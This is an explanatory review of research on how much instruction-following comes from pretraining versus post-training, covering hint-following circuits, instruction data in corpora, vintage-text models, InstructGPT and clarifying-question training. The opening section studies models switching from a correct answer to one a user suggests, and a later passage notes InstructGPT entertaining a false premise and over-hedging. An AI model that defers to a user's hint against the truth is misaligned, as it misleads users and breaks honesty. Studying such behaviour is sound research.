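Comparing two models shows how they differ, but researchers have to change something in a model to learn which differences affect its behaviour. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) does this in unusual detail for an unwanted behaviour. When a user adds "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, a model that would have answered correctly often switches to B. People often blame post-training for this.

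The researchers first looked for the attention heads responsible for the switches. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In three tuned models and across four types of hint, resetting eight heads to what they would have computed without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the switches. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. This experiment did not test whether tuning had created the heads.

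They then copied some of the base model's weights for these heads into the tuned model, which still gave in to hints about as often as before. The difference between the two models therefore doesn't come from those weights, though it could come from other layers, which supply the heads with their input.

Prakhar Gupta and colleagues tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. In chat format, the model then followed hints at least as often as one tuned on 939,000 examples, and resetting the same eight heads reversed 54% to 73% of its switches to the hinted answer. Most of the base models they tested already followed hints in plain text, so tuning only had to make the model carry that behaviour over to chat.

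Even without tuning, adding eight ordinary dialogue turns to the prompt raised the base model's rate of giving in from 22% to 69% on one set of questions. In a separate test, the same texts had no such effect without the user and assistant labels.

Post-training strengthened the behaviour as well as activating it. Hints had a stronger effect after the final reinforcement learning stage in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two models, the researchers swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions from before and after this stage. The swap moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level, so much of the increase came from changes in how those layers direct attention.

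These experiments give much stronger evidence of cause than similar activations do, because the researchers controlled both the training data and the parts of the model they changed. But they cover one habit in multiple-choice tests, and the same heads contributed only modestly to free-form answers. A mechanism found in a base model must have come from pretraining, but the model may still need tuning to learn when to use it.

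## What pretraining corpora already contain

Finding an ability in a base model shows that the ability came from pretraining, but not what kind of text it came from. If the corpus contained requests followed by good answers, the base model has in effect already had some instruction tuning. Experiments that turned a base model into an assistant with a short prompt or a thousand examples would then show only that the model needed little further tuning. Attributing the ability to pretraining would also no longer be an alternative to the multitask view.

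### How requests and answers get into a corpus

Ordinary web text contains many requests with answers, such as trivia pages. Sanh and colleagues suspected that such pages explain much of what large models can do without examples, but they didn't test this. Their explanation is compatible with the superficial alignment hypothesis, because these pages are part of pretraining.

Chatbot output is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because it comes from models that have already had instruction tuning. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people have posted its answers online, often with their prompts, so later corpora can include them. For this reason, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used OpenAI's older davinci-002 as their main base model. They compare it to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which is free of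 fallout. They say nobody can rule out that newer base models such as Llama or Mistral were trained on other models' outputs, but they don't estimate how much.

The early experiments used GPT-3, LaMDA-PT and T5, which all predate ChatGPT, so these base models could not have learned any of their abilities from ChatGPT's answers.

### Instruction data in mid-training

Developers also add instruction data on purpose. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its OLMo models. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that try to tell whether a model trained on a given text, lists 17 billion tokens of FLAN instruction data in OLMo 2's mid-training pool.

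*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens. Of these, 5 billion come from FLAN, 1.1 billion from the instruction-tuning data for Tülu 3, and about 6.5 billion from five sets of synthetic reasoning, in which a model writes out its solution to a problem. So about an eighth of the mix consists of examples of responding to a request or a problem. The FLAN and Tülu 3 data alone contain about 8,000 times as much text as LIMA's thousand examples.

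This affects how we should read several recent experiments. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested their formal version of the superficial alignment hypothesis on Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, comparing models with random weights, after pretraining and after post-training. This comparison doesn't separate ordinary pretraining from mid-training, so some of what they credit to pretraining may come from instruction data. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues found that base OLMo 2 models form internal summaries of instructions. If those models had already been through mid-training, they may have learned to do so from FLAN. A checkpoint saved just before mid-training would be a better baseline in both cases.

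Qwen models raise the same doubt. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) lists Qwen among the models whose developers report including instruction data in pretraining. Two experiments started from later Qwen base models. In one, 20 worked solutions brought out long reasoning. In the other, reinforcement learning taught a model to meet checkable instructions without any instruction tuning. If Alibaba, which develops Qwen, continued to include instruction data in pretraining, both models had already seen such data before the experiments began.

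To avoid this problem, Hewitt and colleagues included the February 2024 version of OLMo-7B. The version matters because the later OLMo 1.7 did have instruction data in its pretraining. Base models pretrained on less instruction data also tend to be older and weaker, so when one fails to follow a request, it may simply lack the skill to do the task.

### Giving old and new models the same practice

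Most developers don't publish their pretraining data, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured its effect indirectly. They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K's school maths problems. They divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports from about then began to mention instruction data and similar practices in pretraining. Then they fitted this equation to the scores:

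$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

$A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in pretraining, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The constant $c_e$ marks the scale at which models start to beat guessing, and $\alpha$ is how fast they improve after that. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation.

The researchers then trained every model on the same data and tested it again. For MMLU, the data was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 maths problems with solutions. In a separate experiment with only older models, they trained one copy of each on this data to see whether that would recreate the gap. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

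| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice | under 1 | under 1 |
| Practised older models' lead over unpractised copies | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal practice | under 1 | under 1 |

Older models gained far more from the practice than newer ones did, as one would expect if the newer models' pretraining had already included something like it.

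The newer models' lead on MMLU had little to do with knowledge. MMLU normally lists four options and asks the model to pick one. When the researchers instead compared the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, the lead fell to under a point. On HellaSwag and the school science test ARC Challenge, newer models had no significant lead in the usual format, but led by 11 or 12 points once the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's format. Leaked test questions can't easily explain this, because only the format changed.

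These results partly support the superficial alignment hypothesis. After equal practice, pretraining computation accounted for nearly all the variation in MMLU scores, whatever the model's age. Before this practice, the Pythia models, whose corpus probably contained little of it, scored no better than chance. Afterwards they followed the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, so they must already have had much of the knowledge but been unable to use it to answer multiple-choice questions. The maths result is less clear, since 600,000 solved problems could teach a model some mathematics.

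The study is also a reason to be careful when comparing base models, because a model's score in a given format depends partly on how much of that format it saw in pretraining. But picking an option and solving a sum are much narrower tasks than answering an open request, so these figures can't show how much instruction data in pretraining helps with a request like the boiler note.

### Adding instructions to pretraining

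Other researchers have added instructions to a corpus and measured the effect. In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read a passage and write instructions and responses about it. They ran it on a fifth of a web corpus of about 100 billion tokens to produce 200 million instruction-response pairs. They then trained small models from scratch on either the corpus with these pairs added or the same number of tokens of plain text.

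Adding instruction pairs to the pretraining data raised average accuracy on nine tests only slightly, from 45.1% to 46.6% for models with 500 million parameters and from 48.6% to 49.7% for models with 1.3 billion. The effect on later tuning matters more here. When Daixuan Cheng and colleagues tuned both 500-million-parameter models on instructions, the one that had seen pairs in pretraining quickly overtook the other on MMLU and kept improving steadily. Neither had scored a full point above chance before tuning, so the pairs had prepared the model for tuning in a way its earlier score didn't show. Instruction data already in a pretraining corpus could likewise make a small tuning set look sufficient.

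In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) pretrained models only on instructions and answers. They turned about 18 million queries, mostly from real users, into templates (such as a request for a summary of some topic) and matched the templates to web documents. A small model filled in the details and picked out an answer, at least 80% of which had to be copied from the document. They then trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on either the plain documents or the instruction-answer pairs, using the same number of tokens for each.

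With 300 billion tokens, the model trained on request-answer pairs scored 33.0% on MixEval, a selection of questions from other benchmarks, while the model trained on documents scored 24.0%. On general requests, a model judge preferred the response from the model trained on pairs 63.6% of the time. So reformatting the same source material as requests and answers made the model more useful, even though the answers were mostly copied text.

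The model trained on plain documents also did surprisingly well, winning the other 36.4% of comparisons without any instruction tuning. Patel and colleagues report that all their models answered prompts reasonably well, with few degenerate responses. They had labelled each prompt "Instruction" and "Answer" and always took the most probable token, a setup that Zhao and colleagues had found to help base models considerably. The web documents may also have contained requests with answers. The model's opponent was a small model with no further tuning, so this win rate isn't comparable with those of base models against tuned ones.

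Not all question-and-answer data helped. A model trained on a different synthetic set, which appended reading-comprehension questions to documents, lost to the FineInstructions model 76.1% of the time, more often than the plain model did. Patel and colleagues suggest that the other set's tasks were too narrow. Their explanation agrees with the finding from multitask tuning that variety matters more than quantity, but the two sets also differ in other ways. For example, many of the appended questions made sense only next to their document.

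No model in that comparison had plain pretraining followed by ordinary instruction tuning, which is what most developers did before mid-training became common. The experiment therefore shows that instructions are useful pretraining data, but not that including them so early is better than training on a few of them at the end.

### Models trained only on old text

Books printed before 1931 contain no chatbot output and no modern instruction data. Models trained only on such text therefore come close to a clean test of whether ordinary text can teach a model to follow intent. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) calls them "vintage" language models and introduces talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text.

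To teach the model to converse, the developers took pairs of instructions and responses from old reference works, including etiquette manuals, encyclopedias and letter-writing manuals, according to the model card, *talkie-1930-13b-it*. They then used reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge. These sources show that using old text doesn't remove every form of the problem, because a letter-writing manual may well describe a tenant whose house needs repairs and then give a suitable letter to the landlord.

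Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care to keep modern language out of the tuning. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. They tuned one version on 1,030 examples, following LIMA's design. Claude Opus wrote the requests for 1,000 of them and people reviewed the results, but each response could use only words from a historical passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". The other 30 examples were dialogues, half from parliamentary debates and the rest from works such as catechisms. They tuned a second version on 287,860 examples, after training TypewriterLM itself to write a request to fit each response.

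The main comparison was with GPT-1900, a model about half the size that was trained on pre-1900 text and tuned on responses a modern language model had written freely. On 376 general requests that a model of the period could plausibly answer, the version with 1,030 examples won 46.5% of comparisons and the version with 287,860 won 42.0%. Using about 280 times as many examples evidently didn't help, at least with examples of this kind.

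The larger set seems to have helped more with exact requirements. On 263 prompts from IFEval, the version with 1,030 examples was significantly worse than talkie on all four measures, but the version with the larger set was significantly worse on only one. Similarly, LIMA's thousand examples had been more reliable for producing answers that satisfied human judges than for teaching the model to follow a specified structure.

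All these models did poorly on IFEval, with talkie scoring 22.6% and GPT-1900 15.4% on one of its measures. Old books may teach a model less about following instructions, but these models also trained on far less text than modern ones, and the tests are in modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote HellaSwag questions in 19th-century prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Alibaba's Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Tests in modern English therefore probably understate what the historical models can do.

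Questions about history give clearer evidence for elicitation. Luo and colleagues described an event and asked the model to explain it and give the year. For events before 1913, the base model added something correct to the description 6.1% of the time, compared with 20.5% for the version tuned on 1,030 examples and 20.3% for the version tuned on the larger set. A thousand short examples can't have covered many of the 576 events, so the base model must have learned most of these facts in pretraining but failed to state them. Tuning raised talkie's score much more, from 8.8% to 53.3%, though its tuning data came partly from encyclopedias and may have supplied some of the answers.

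Some later text got into the corpus. TypewriterLM could give 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. Luo and colleagues traced this to a long-running series of reports on mineral resources, which their filter had let through because the series began in 1882. An earlier version could also refer to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the corpus included a congressional journal that began in 1789. Such leaks are a problem for historians, but a few late volumes of official records are unlikely to have taught the model to act as an assistant.

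TypewriterLM therefore shows that about a thousand examples can produce a basic assistant from a model that has almost certainly never seen a chatbot's answer. How much the base model could do before tuning is less clear, because Luo and colleagues left it out of the comparison on general requests. A good next experiment would be response tuning, which here would mean training the base model on historical responses without the requests. If it could then follow requests, it must have learned from old books how answers relate to requests.

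## Evidence from real users and production training

Most of the experiments so far tested models on research datasets or on prompts that researchers wrote. A company with customers can test models on what those customers ask for. Ouyang and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind when they trained InstructGPT. Later developers' training recipes are also evidence, because they show how much post-training developers think is worth doing.

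### How OpenAI gathered and judged requests

The InstructGPT team took most of its customer prompts from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could try models. OpenAI notified customers that it might train on what they typed. The team removed near-duplicates, kept at most 200 prompts per customer, and tested only on prompts from customers whose prompts it had not used in training.

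This method only works once people have a model that accepts instructions. Customers seldom sent instructions to plain GPT-3, so contractors wrote the first prompts themselves. Some were arbitrary tasks, some included worked examples, and some matched uses that customers had described when applying for access. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the prompts for the demonstrations, and customers wrote 1,430. Customers supplied most of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning.

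The demonstrations were short. Based on their average lengths, the responses totaled roughly 550,000 tokens, less text than in LIMA's thousand examples.

About 40 contractors judged the models. They rated each response from 1 to 7, noted whether it attempted the right task and met any stated constraints, and ranked the responses to each prompt. Pairs of contractors agreed about 73% of the time. A second group, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so InstructGPT's advantage didn't come only from matching its trainers' taste. In the final tests, the team told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks.

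### A small tuned model against a large base model

The contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt that won the researchers' one-hour contest. The largest InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons against GPT-3 without the prompt and still won 71% against GPT-3 with it, so the prompt closed less than half of the gap to an even 50%.

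Customers had written the test prompts for an early InstructGPT, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, many of which start a text for the model to continue. The results didn't change significantly.

The small model was much worse than GPT-3 on several research tests, which Ouyang and colleagues ran without worked examples:

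| Test | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | 55.2 | 78.1 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD 2.0) | 45.5 | 64.3 |
| French to English translation | 25.8 | 38.9 |

Contractors preferred the InstructGPT model even though it was about a hundred times smaller than GPT-3, so greater knowledge or skill can't explain their preference. The InstructGPT models were more likely than GPT-3 to attempt the right task and follow explicit constraints, which evidently mattered more for most customers' requests. This is good evidence that scale alone doesn't produce intent following, but it doesn't show whether GPT-3 already had the ability and only needed a better prompt or a few hundred examples to bring it out.

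### Research tasks and customers' requests

Ouyang and colleagues also tested multitask tuning on their customers' requests. They tuned two more copies of the largest GPT-3, one on about a million examples from FLAN's data and the other on about a million from T0's. Both did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt. But in comparisons with a copy tuned only on the roughly 13,000 demonstrations, the FLAN version won about 30% of the time and the T0 version about 27%.

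None of these three copies had preference training, so this comparison is fairer than the one with the finished InstructGPT, which beat both versions almost 80% of the time. More research data would probably not have helped, because the FLAN version's score from the reward model levelled off after about 400,000 examples.

The researchers' main explanation is that research datasets favour tasks a program can easily score, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The researchers add that research datasets can't easily match the variety of what real users type.

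Yizhong Wang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their much smaller Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT by ten points on unseen research tasks. The prompts are a better explanation for this than the choice of measure, because they had the same layout as Tk-Instruct's training data and mostly called for short answers, unlike a customer's request for a story about a bear at the beach. The measure doesn't explain the result, since crowdworkers' judgements of several of the models agreed closely with the overlap scores.

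So each model won on requests that resembled its tuning data. Each kind of tuning also helped somewhat on the other kind of request. Tuning GPT-3 on FLAN's or T0's data improved its responses to customers' requests, and InstructGPT beat untuned GPT-3 by seven points on the research tasks.

This is hard to explain under the strongest form of either position. If tuning only switched on a general ability to follow instructions, a million research examples should have worked as well as 13,000 demonstrations. If training on many tasks built a fully general ability, the versions trained on FLAN and T0 should have had it. The results fit a weaker form of either view. Tuning may select among many formats, in which case the data must include the ones users need, or it may teach an ability that extends only to requests fairly close to those in the data.

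### Languages and code

More than 96% of InstructGPT's tuning data was in English, and very little of it involved code. The model could still follow some instructions in other languages and answer questions about programs. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote one in French, while GPT-3 responded with three more story prompts, also in French. InstructGPT gave a nearly correct explanation when asked what a list in a short program was for, while GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options.

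Ouyang and colleagues suggest that their models had generalized the notion of "following instructions", as the multitask view predicts. A defender of the superficial alignment hypothesis can reply that the knowledge of French and programming must have come from pretraining, and that GPT-3 answered the code question in about half of its attempts. In that case, tuning made an existing behaviour more frequent.

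The examples don't show which of these explanations is right. The researchers picked the prompts to illustrate the behaviour and didn't measure how common it was, and they noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages. Yizhong Wang and colleagues' results on 35 research tasks in languages other than English give some idea of the size of the effect. InstructGPT scored 52.8, GPT-3 scored 51.3, and copying the output of a worked example scored 50.3. Tuning therefore added 1.5 points, compared with seven in English. But because copying did so well, these tasks may be a poor measure of improvement.

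Some habits didn't carry over even within English. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because few of their training prompts contained a false premise. They also think the model hedged too much on simple questions partly because they told contractors to reward humility. If they are right, whether tuning taught each habit depended on what the data contained.

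### Published training recipes

Open recipes from 2025 and 2026 use far more examples than InstructGPT did. The Allen Institute's *Olmo 3* lists 2,152,112 prompts for instruction tuning its chat model, Olmo 3 Instruct, and 259,922 for preference training, followed by reinforcement learning. Training also starts from a version already tuned on more than two million examples of long reasoning, which raised the chat model's average score on ten tests from 44.5 to 47.8.

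Developers evidently haven't settled which training stage is best for teaching instruction following. NVIDIA has arranged the later stages in several ways. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes instruction tuning, then reinforcement learning in many environments at once, then reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), human feedback is again a separate stage near the end, partly to improve instruction following. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines human feedback and checkable rewards in a single stage, while Nemotron-Cascade 2 put reinforcement learning on instructions first. By contrast, *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) credits supervised tuning with teaching instruction following, along with response formatting and the chat template.

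Scores after each stage show what the extra training improves. These are for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct:

| Test | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of requirement (IFEval) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Unfamiliar kinds of requirement (IFBench) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| General requests, model judge (AlpacaEval) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
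| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |

The later stages barely changed the IFEval score, but they raised the maths score fivefold. Preference training greatly raised the judge's ratings of the model, and reinforcement learning then reversed part of that gain. The model got better at following unfamiliar requirements at every stage. The reasoning version's IFBench score rose from 47.6 to 68.1 when reinforcement learning was extended from 750 steps to 2,300, and its overall performance had still not levelled off.

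### What each kind of data adds

The Olmo team also measured the effect of each kind of tuning data. It tuned the older OLMo 2 on a base mix of 100,000 examples, then on the same mix plus up to 100,000 examples of a single kind.

| Tuning data | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 5.8 | 61.7 |
| With FLAN's research tasks | 5.8 | 60.3 |
| With real users' chats (WildChat) | 19.2 | 59.7 |
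| With exact requirements | 5.5 | 74.1 |
| With maths | 5.4 | 54.0 |

The first three rows fit what Ouyang and colleagues had found three years earlier. Training on research tasks did not improve the score on general requests, while training on real users' prompts more than tripled it. FLAN's data did raise the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 29.5 to 35.0. Training on exact requirements improved the IFEval score but not the score on general requests, so these forms of instruction following seem to need different data.

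In a similar experiment for the reasoning model, the base mix contained only long worked reasoning, so it comes closest to showing what a model loses without instruction data. The model scored 35.7 on IFEval when trained on that mix alone, 48.8 with real users' chats added, and 70.4 with examples containing exact requirements added. Learning to reason at length did not make the model reliable at following instructions, even though OLMo 2 had probably seen FLAN's data in mid-training.

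These experiments show which kinds of data help, but not how many examples a model needs. The added data contained tens of thousands of examples, but a few hundred might have achieved much of the same gain. Adding six examples of structured responses noticeably improved LIMA.

### What heavy spending shows

Post-training once used very little computation compared with pretraining. Tuning the largest GPT-3 on demonstrations took 0.13% of the computation used to pretrain it, and the reinforcement learning run took 1.6%. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model Olmo 3 Think, pretraining and mid-training lasted about 47 days and post-training about nine. The nine days include repeated runs to find good settings, evaluations and breakdowns, so post-training's share of the computation was smaller than its share of the time. Extending the reinforcement learning then took another 21 days on part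 of the cluster.

Developers' heavy spending on instruction tuning does not show that base models lack the ability to follow a user's intent, because much of that spending is for other things. Only about a fifth of the instruction-tuning prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct are general chat or exact instructions. The rest include maths, code, logic puzzles, safety and the use of software tools.

Developers also try to raise scores rather than find the smallest dataset that works. The Olmo team found that nearly every dataset it tried improved at least one test, so it put some of each into the final mix. Language models wrote many of the responses, so another 100,000 examples cost much less than if people had written them. A developer in this position will keep adding data as long as scores rise, whether the model is learning something new or becoming more reliable at something it could already do.

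Dependability alone can justify a large post-training budget. Suppose a lightly tuned model properly handles 95% of requests like the boiler note, and heavy post-training raises this to 99.5%. For a service with a million such requests a day, failures fall from 50,000 to 5,000, which makes the product much better even though the lightly tuned model clearly had the ability already.

The Olmo team sees no conflict between heavy post-training and elicitation. It designed the base model so that abilities such as instruction following could be "easily elicited during post-training", and then used millions of examples to elicit them. The team's use of the word "elicited" isn't evidence that post-training works that way. Mid-training also included instruction data, so some of what post-training brings out may come from that earlier tuning.

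Even heavily post-trained models can improve. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, gave NVIDIA's finished model more reinforcement learning on tasks built by experts. They trained only a small set of added weights for each of five datasets. Scores on the twelve main tests rose by 4.5 to 13.8 points, with the smallest gain on IFBench and a gain of 8.3 on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. Both researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data, so they have an interest in showing that such tasks help. Their result counts against the idea that instruction following is complete once a model has learned the format of a chat. But we can't tell from the size of the added weights whether the training taught the model new skills, because a small change can also make it use old ones more consistently.

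## Ambiguous and underspecified requests

Most of the experiments so far use clear requests. Real requests often leave something out, and following the user's intent then means working out what is missing or asking about it. Post-training seems to matter more for these requests than for clear ones. But few studies compare base and tuned models directly, and the two most useful date from 2022 and 2023.

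### Three abilities in one request

Suppose a tenant types "Write to my landlord about the boiler." The assistant has to infer the most likely meaning from the context. The tenant probably has a broken boiler and wants a letter asking for a repair, unless they have just mentioned a high gas bill. The assistant should also recognize that the tenant could mean something else, such as an overdue safety inspection, and then decide whether to ask or guess.

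Asking has a cost too. If the likeliest reading has probability $p$, a wrong guess costs the user $L$, and answering a question costs $c$, a question that settles the matter is worth asking when

$$(1 - p)\,L > c$$

A tenant who receives the wrong draft loses only a few seconds, so guessing is reasonable. If an agent will also send the letter, the loss $L$ is much larger. The assistant can also state its assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies agents that do research for users, classifies responses by whether the agent asks for clarification, states an assumption or shows no sign of noticing the missing information.

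Predicting text plausibly trains a model to choose a reading. If $r$ is a possible reading of a request $x$, the probability of a response $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

Pretraining corrects a model that gives too much weight to an unlikely reading, because the model then predicts the text that follows badly. Less likely readings still contribute to the prediction. If a base model wrote ten letters for the tenant, eight might ask for a repair and two for an inspection, but each letter would follow one reading without mentioning the other.

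Pretraining gives a model less incentive to ask clarifying questions. Base models can produce them because forum threads and interviews contain them, but a model learns to ask where a person in such a text would ask, whether or not it needs the information. Pretraining doesn't reward the model for asking a question whose answer would help it respond correctly.

### Base and tuned models compared

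*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could choose the right reading of an ambiguous task. The models are obsolete, but the design is still useful. Each prompt contained sentences labelled X or Y and a new sentence to label. Every sentence had two features that might determine the label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" contains an animal and an outdoor location. If that sentence is labelled X and a sentence about a researcher in a museum is labelled Y, the label could depend on the subject or the place. An explicit instruction or more examples would show which.

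People given an explicit instruction made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. Two large OpenAI models trained on human feedback did nearly as well, while the 175-billion-parameter base GPT-3 did poorly, as did smaller models trained on feedback. When people and models received up to 20 examples instead of an instruction, the feedback-trained text-davinci-002 did better than people, and the 175-billion-parameter base GPT-3 did worse than a base model with 6.7 billion parameters.

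This suggests that post-training helps models choose the intended reading, at least when the models are large. However, OpenAI had not published the sizes or training data of its feedback-trained models, so they may also have differed in pretraining. Tamkin and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by tuning the large base model on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks and testing it on the other two. The tuned model matched text-davinci-002, and seemed to beat it on the first eight examples. Tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied brought no improvement, so learning the format can't explain the gain. The model seems to have needed practice with competing readings. The six tasks were very similar, though, so this doesn't show that such practice would help with open requests.

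Early tuning on clarifying questions was less successful. *CLAM* (2022) reports that Krasheninnikov and colleagues tuned a GPT-3 model of the same size on conversations in which an assistant asked about an ambiguous request before answering. The model's accuracy on ambiguous questions improved only slightly.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, studied asking itself. They took conversations between people, gave a model everything up to one of the expert's turns, and had it write that turn. GPT-4 then labelled clarifying questions, which check what the other person meant, and follow-up questions, which ask for more information. To see whether models asked in the same places as people, the researchers used Cohen's kappa:

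$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. The table compares versions of Llama 7B on emotional support conversations. It shows $\kappa$ multiplied by 100, so 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. DPO and PPO are methods of preference training.

| Who writes the turn | Turns with a follow-up question | Turns with a clarifying question | Agreement with people on when to clarify |
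|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% | 3.1% | 48 |
| Base model | 15.6% | 3.0% | 14 |
| After instruction tuning | 15.2% | 2.2% | 14 |
| After instruction tuning and DPO | 11.2% | 2.1% | 5 |
| After instruction tuning and PPO | 12.1% | 2.6% | 7 |

The base model asked clarifying questions as often as people did, which complicates the argument that pretraining gives a model little reason to ask. But it mostly asked them at different points than people did. It may have learned how often a counsellor asks without learning when a question is needed. Instruction tuning did not improve the timing, and preference training made it worse.

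Clarifying questions are rare in these conversations, and the margin of error on the human rate alone is 1.2 points, so the differences in that column may be due to chance. The fall in follow-up questions is clearer. Shaikh and colleagues also tested another model, Mistral-7B, at ten points during each stage of training. Its agreement with people showed no trend during instruction tuning but fell as preference training went on.

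One possible reason is that the preference data favored responses without questions. In UltraFeedback, which was used for Mistral, 13.8% of preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. Prompting ChatGPT to ask questions did not solve the problem. Its rate of follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, well above the human rate, but it asked few clarifying questions, and their placement was no better than chance.

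### Why ratings of one reply favour a guess

In ordinary preference training, a judge compares possible replies without seeing how the conversation would continue. Suppose that 70 of 100 tenants who send the boiler request want a repair, 20 want an inspection and 10 want to dispute a bill. A letter asking for a repair immediately satisfies 70 of them, while a question about what they want satisfies none yet, even if answering it would get all 100 the right letter. A reward model trained on such judgments will probably score the letter higher, and training a language model on that reward then makes it less likely to ask questions.

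Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that this is why models seldom ask. They proposed that judges should answer the model's question, read its next reply and only then give a rating. They tested the idea with simulated users and short factual questions, many of which had several acceptable answers. If $k$ users each want a different answer $y_i$, and the model gives user $i$ the answer $\hat{y}_i$ after hearing their reply, the score of a clarifying question is

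$$s = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

The score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. The researchers scored immediate answers the same way as clarifying questions, and preferred the immediate answer in a tie. In the tenants' case, the repair letter would score 0.7 and a perfect clarifying question would score 1.

They trained three base models to ask clarifying questions and compared later-turn scores with those of a standard reward model. The table shows, from 0 to 100, how well the final answers matched what users wanted.

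| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to answer immediately | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Tuned to ask first | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, plus preferences over single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, plus preferences after the later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Later-turn preferences beat single-reply preferences by four to six points. Only part of the benefit of asking came from resolving ambiguity. On questions with only one acceptable answer, Llama-2-7B's score rose from 25.4 when it answered immediately to 38.3 with the best training. The simulated user knew the answer and probably gave hints, although the researchers discarded replies that contained the answer.

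Deciding when to ask was harder. Michael Zhang's team also trained a version of Llama-2-7B that could either ask or answer. In 53.7% of cases, its choice matched human labels of whether the question was ambiguous, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It did better at answering directly when a question was clear and its own answer would be right, scoring 61.9% against 55.4% for random choices. The model may have learned more about when it knew the answer than about when the question was ambiguous.

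### Rewards that cover a whole conversation

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea to longer tasks. For each possible reply, a simulated user continued the conversation for a few turns. The reward combined task success with a model judge's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for length, so needless questions lowered it.

One user wanted a function to split a text file into words. The untrained model assumed the user also wanted the text converted to lower case and common words removed, and its final program was wrong. The trained model asked about such choices first, and its program passed every test. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the untrained model's reply, but the trained model's question received a higher reward for later turns.

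The trained versions improved task performance by an average of 18.5%, in relative terms, over the same Llama-3.1-8B model prompted to ask questions. The absolute gains were smaller. On maths problems, for example, accuracy was 12.5% with the prompt and 16.5% with the best training. In a study with 201 people writing documents, training the model raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

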